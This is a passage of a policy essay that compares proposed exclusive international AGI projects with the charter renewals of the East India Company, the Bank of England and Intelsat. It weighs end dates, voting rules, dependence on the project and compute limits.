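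Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to expire could spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and that if the end date is known, everyone with an interest in renewal will know when to apply pressure. He does not discuss chartered companies, but both warnings have parallels in their history. Private merchants had built up a large trade at Canton before the East India Company's China monopoly ended in 1833, though this is the looser parallel because their trade was already legal and profitable. The outports timed their petitions of 1812 and 1813 to the end of the Company's charter term.

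The outports' campaign also suggests that such pressure is not always harmful. Excluded merchants could not vote in the Company's affairs, so the end of a term was their best chance to be heard. The holder of an AGI monopoly would lobby too, but it could do so in any year, not only at renewal.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Presumably it would also end if they could not agree on an extension, which is how the two American banks lost their federal charters. If an exclusive project had the same rule, a deadlock would open AGI development to everyone.

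Two of the treaties he surveys show other ways to handle an end date. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any signatory could end the agreement after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice. This resembles the Bank of England's option date, except that any one party could end the agreement for all of them. When New START, a ten-year nuclear arms treaty, had one month left to run, the United States and Russia extended it by five years. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

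### Who already uses the comparison

In 2026, several writers compared modern companies with the East India Company, mostly to make a point about corporate power. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) compare it with SpaceX, which launched close to 80 percent of all the mass sent to orbit in 2025, in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. They argue that a government in a race with a foreign power hesitates to restrain its own leading company, and usually acts only after a crisis. They think the same might apply to AI.

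One passage in their paper suggests that governments use their purchases from space companies to obtain concessions, as they once used the periodic renewal of charters. It adds that governments disciplined chartered companies through renewal "rather than through external regulatory oversight". That is too strong for the East India Company after 1784, when a government board supervised its Indian affairs between renewals. Parliament used both renewal and oversight, and a government could do the same with an AGI project.

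*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares the Company with the laboratories that build the most advanced AI. It argues that countries that cannot inspect, copy or refuse those laboratories' systems will gradually lose control over their own rules. Its remedies include guarantees that a country can leave a supplier. Such a guarantee would help one customer leave, whereas the end of a charter term opened the whole trade to competitors.

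*America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, uses Adam Smith's criticism of the Company to oppose government shareholdings. It objects to the American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the leading AI companies. It argues that a government cannot neutrally regulate a company in which it owns shares.

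None of the three AI proposals discusses how charters were renewed, so the five comparisons below are inferences from the historical cases, except for facts credited to a named source.

### Would governments depend on the project?

Chartered companies kept the work that nobody else could quickly take over. Governments that ran their defences and public services on one project's AI would probably find it just as hard to shut that project down. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe a recent dispute of this kind, in which President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts and the company's chief executive threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station.

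Profits could add to the dependence. MacAskill would give the United States 52 percent of the project's equity and profits, so the American government would lose income if it opened the field to competitors. The CEI's objection to government shareholders applies more directly here than to Intel, because the government would also help decide whether the monopoly continued.

In other ways an AGI project could be easier to control than the chartered companies were. The Bank of England lent the government money it did not have, whereas member states would pay for the AGI project themselves. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would own the models and outside companies would only build them, so governments could change contractors without losing the systems. The exclusive right to train new models could also end while the project kept running the old ones, much as Parliament separated the East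 India Company's trade from its rule of India.

None of the chartered companies could have overpowered the government that reviewed it. The East India Company had a large army, but it was in Asia. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any one member state. MacAskill proposes kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding country could use. These would protect the members against one country seizing the project, but a government that depended on the project's systems might be reluctant to switch them off.

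### Who would be left to object?

An exclusive AGI project would start with strong rivals, because several wealthy companies already build advanced models. Those rivals might be much weaker by the time of a renewal. Glasgow's merchants could prosper in cotton and the West India trade while the law kept them out of India, and when the law changed they mainly needed ships and goods. By contrast, a company barred from training large models for ten years would lose many of its specialists and fall far behind. MAGIC would make this worse, because Hausenloy and colleagues propose that its scientists sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they leave.

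MacAskill's higher limit would let companies keep more of their skills. He would also let them buy shares in the project and compete for its contracts, partly to win their support. This could make the project easier to start and harder to end, since the companies best able to challenge it would earn money from it. The Dutch government got a similar result in 1602 by merging rival merchants into one company.

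Intelsat shows how excluded parties can catch up. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s but realised they lacked the technology. By the 1980s Intelsat was competing with regional systems, including a European one. Two of Intelsat's rules probably helped. Members had free access to its inventions and technical data, and the definitive agreements gave them a procedure for setting up separate systems.

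An AGI project could copy the charter renewal procedure, but it could not allow free access to its methods. Both MAGIC and MacAskill's project would guard their methods closely, because a thief could use them to build something dangerous. If that secrecy worked, fewer outsiders would be able to take over or compete when the project's term ended.

### What could reviewers compare it with?

Critics of the East India Company's China monopoly could compare it with American traders and with tea prices in open markets. MAGIC would prevent such comparisons, since nobody else in the world could legally build a similar system. Reviewers would have to judge its cost, speed and safety mainly on information from its own staff. Parliament had the same problem with the Bank of England in 1781.

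MacAskill's project would probably have a foreign competitor. He would invite China to join but presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founding member. Under his proposal, countries that kept training advanced models would lose AI-related trade. Members could compare their project with a Chinese one, but the competition would also give them a reason not to interfere with their own, a reluctance that Marcuzzi and Terzi describe.

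Hausenloy and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids part of this problem, in which MAGIC could consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They suggest this because a single laboratory might limit innovation, and they accept that several would be harder to secure. Reviewers could compare the laboratories' safety records, although all the laboratories would belong to the same monopoly and might share its interest in renewal.

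### One legislature or many governments?

Parliament could end a charter by its own decision, while MAGIC would rest on a treaty among many states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties to a treaty with no termination clause can end it at any time, but only if all of them consent. A single party usually cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

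MAGIC's monopoly would be harder to end without an end date than with one, because one signatory could probably block its closure. Even the charter that James I granted "forever" in 1609 was easier to end, since the king could still withdraw it.

Under MacAskill's voting rules, changes to the treaty need two-thirds of the votes, and all the shareholders other than the United States would together have at most 48 percent. If the definitive arrangements count as a change to the treaty, the United States could therefore block them. It could also narrowly pass them with the support of the other eight founders, whose combined 15 percent would bring the total to 67 percent.

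The draft treaty also has a gap. Companies may buy up to 23 percent of the equity but cannot vote. If they bought 22 percent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States alone would have

52 / (100 − 22) = 2/3

of the votes. Elsewhere in the note, MacAskill also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would be six of the nine. That rule would close the gap, but he left it out of the draft treaty.

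The Dutch Republic is the closest historical parallel, because seven provinces had to decide together. The Dutch East India Company carried on for more than three years after its charter ran out in 1643. An AGI project might do the same if its members missed their deadline.

Intelsat's members reached an agreement, and the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes. But Forethought points out that AGI would have greater benefits and more important military uses than communications satellites. A government with a large lead in AGI would have much more to lose by keeping a similar promise.

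### Are twenty-year terms too long for AI?

A British charter term of about twenty years suited a trade in which a letter to Asia took months. AI changes much faster. Finke estimates that the leading American models are about seven months ahead of the leading Chinese ones, so even a five-year term would be more than eight times as long as the American lead. MacAskill's final deadline of 2045, which would apply if AGI arrived after 2040 or never, is nineteen years after he wrote the draft, almost a full East India charter term.

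A monopoly defined by computing power would also change during its term. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result each year. After five years, a company under the limit could get results that once took 32 times as much computation. To keep rivals at the same capability, the project would have to cut a limit of 10^27 FLOP to about 3 × 10^25. After twenty years, it would have to cut the original limit by a factor of about a million.

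MacAskill leaves such changes to the project itself and does not list them among the decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. A simple majority could therefore probably change the scope of the monopoly in any year, and the United States alone would have that majority. Parliament also changed the Bank of England's monopoly mid-term, in 1826, but to let competitors in. A project that set the limit on its rivals would have more reason than Parliament did to keep them out.

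The usual objection to short terms, that they discourage long-term investment, is weaker for an AGI project because governments would pay for much of the investment themselves. The East India Company made this objection when it complained that nobody would plant an orchard on a short lease. A short term has a different drawback, which follows from Finke's warning about preparation. He reports that the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. An excluded company could therefore wait until the last year of a five-year term, when it had a better idea whether the monopoly would end, and still be ready to start training on the day it did.

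Governments could instead tie the review to what AI can do. MacAskill partly does this by starting his five-year period when AGI arrives, with an expert committee to settle the date if necessary. People could dispute that date more easily than a fixed date such as 1 August 1705. The holder would have a reason to deny that its systems had reached AGI, and the committee might have to rely on the holder's own tests.
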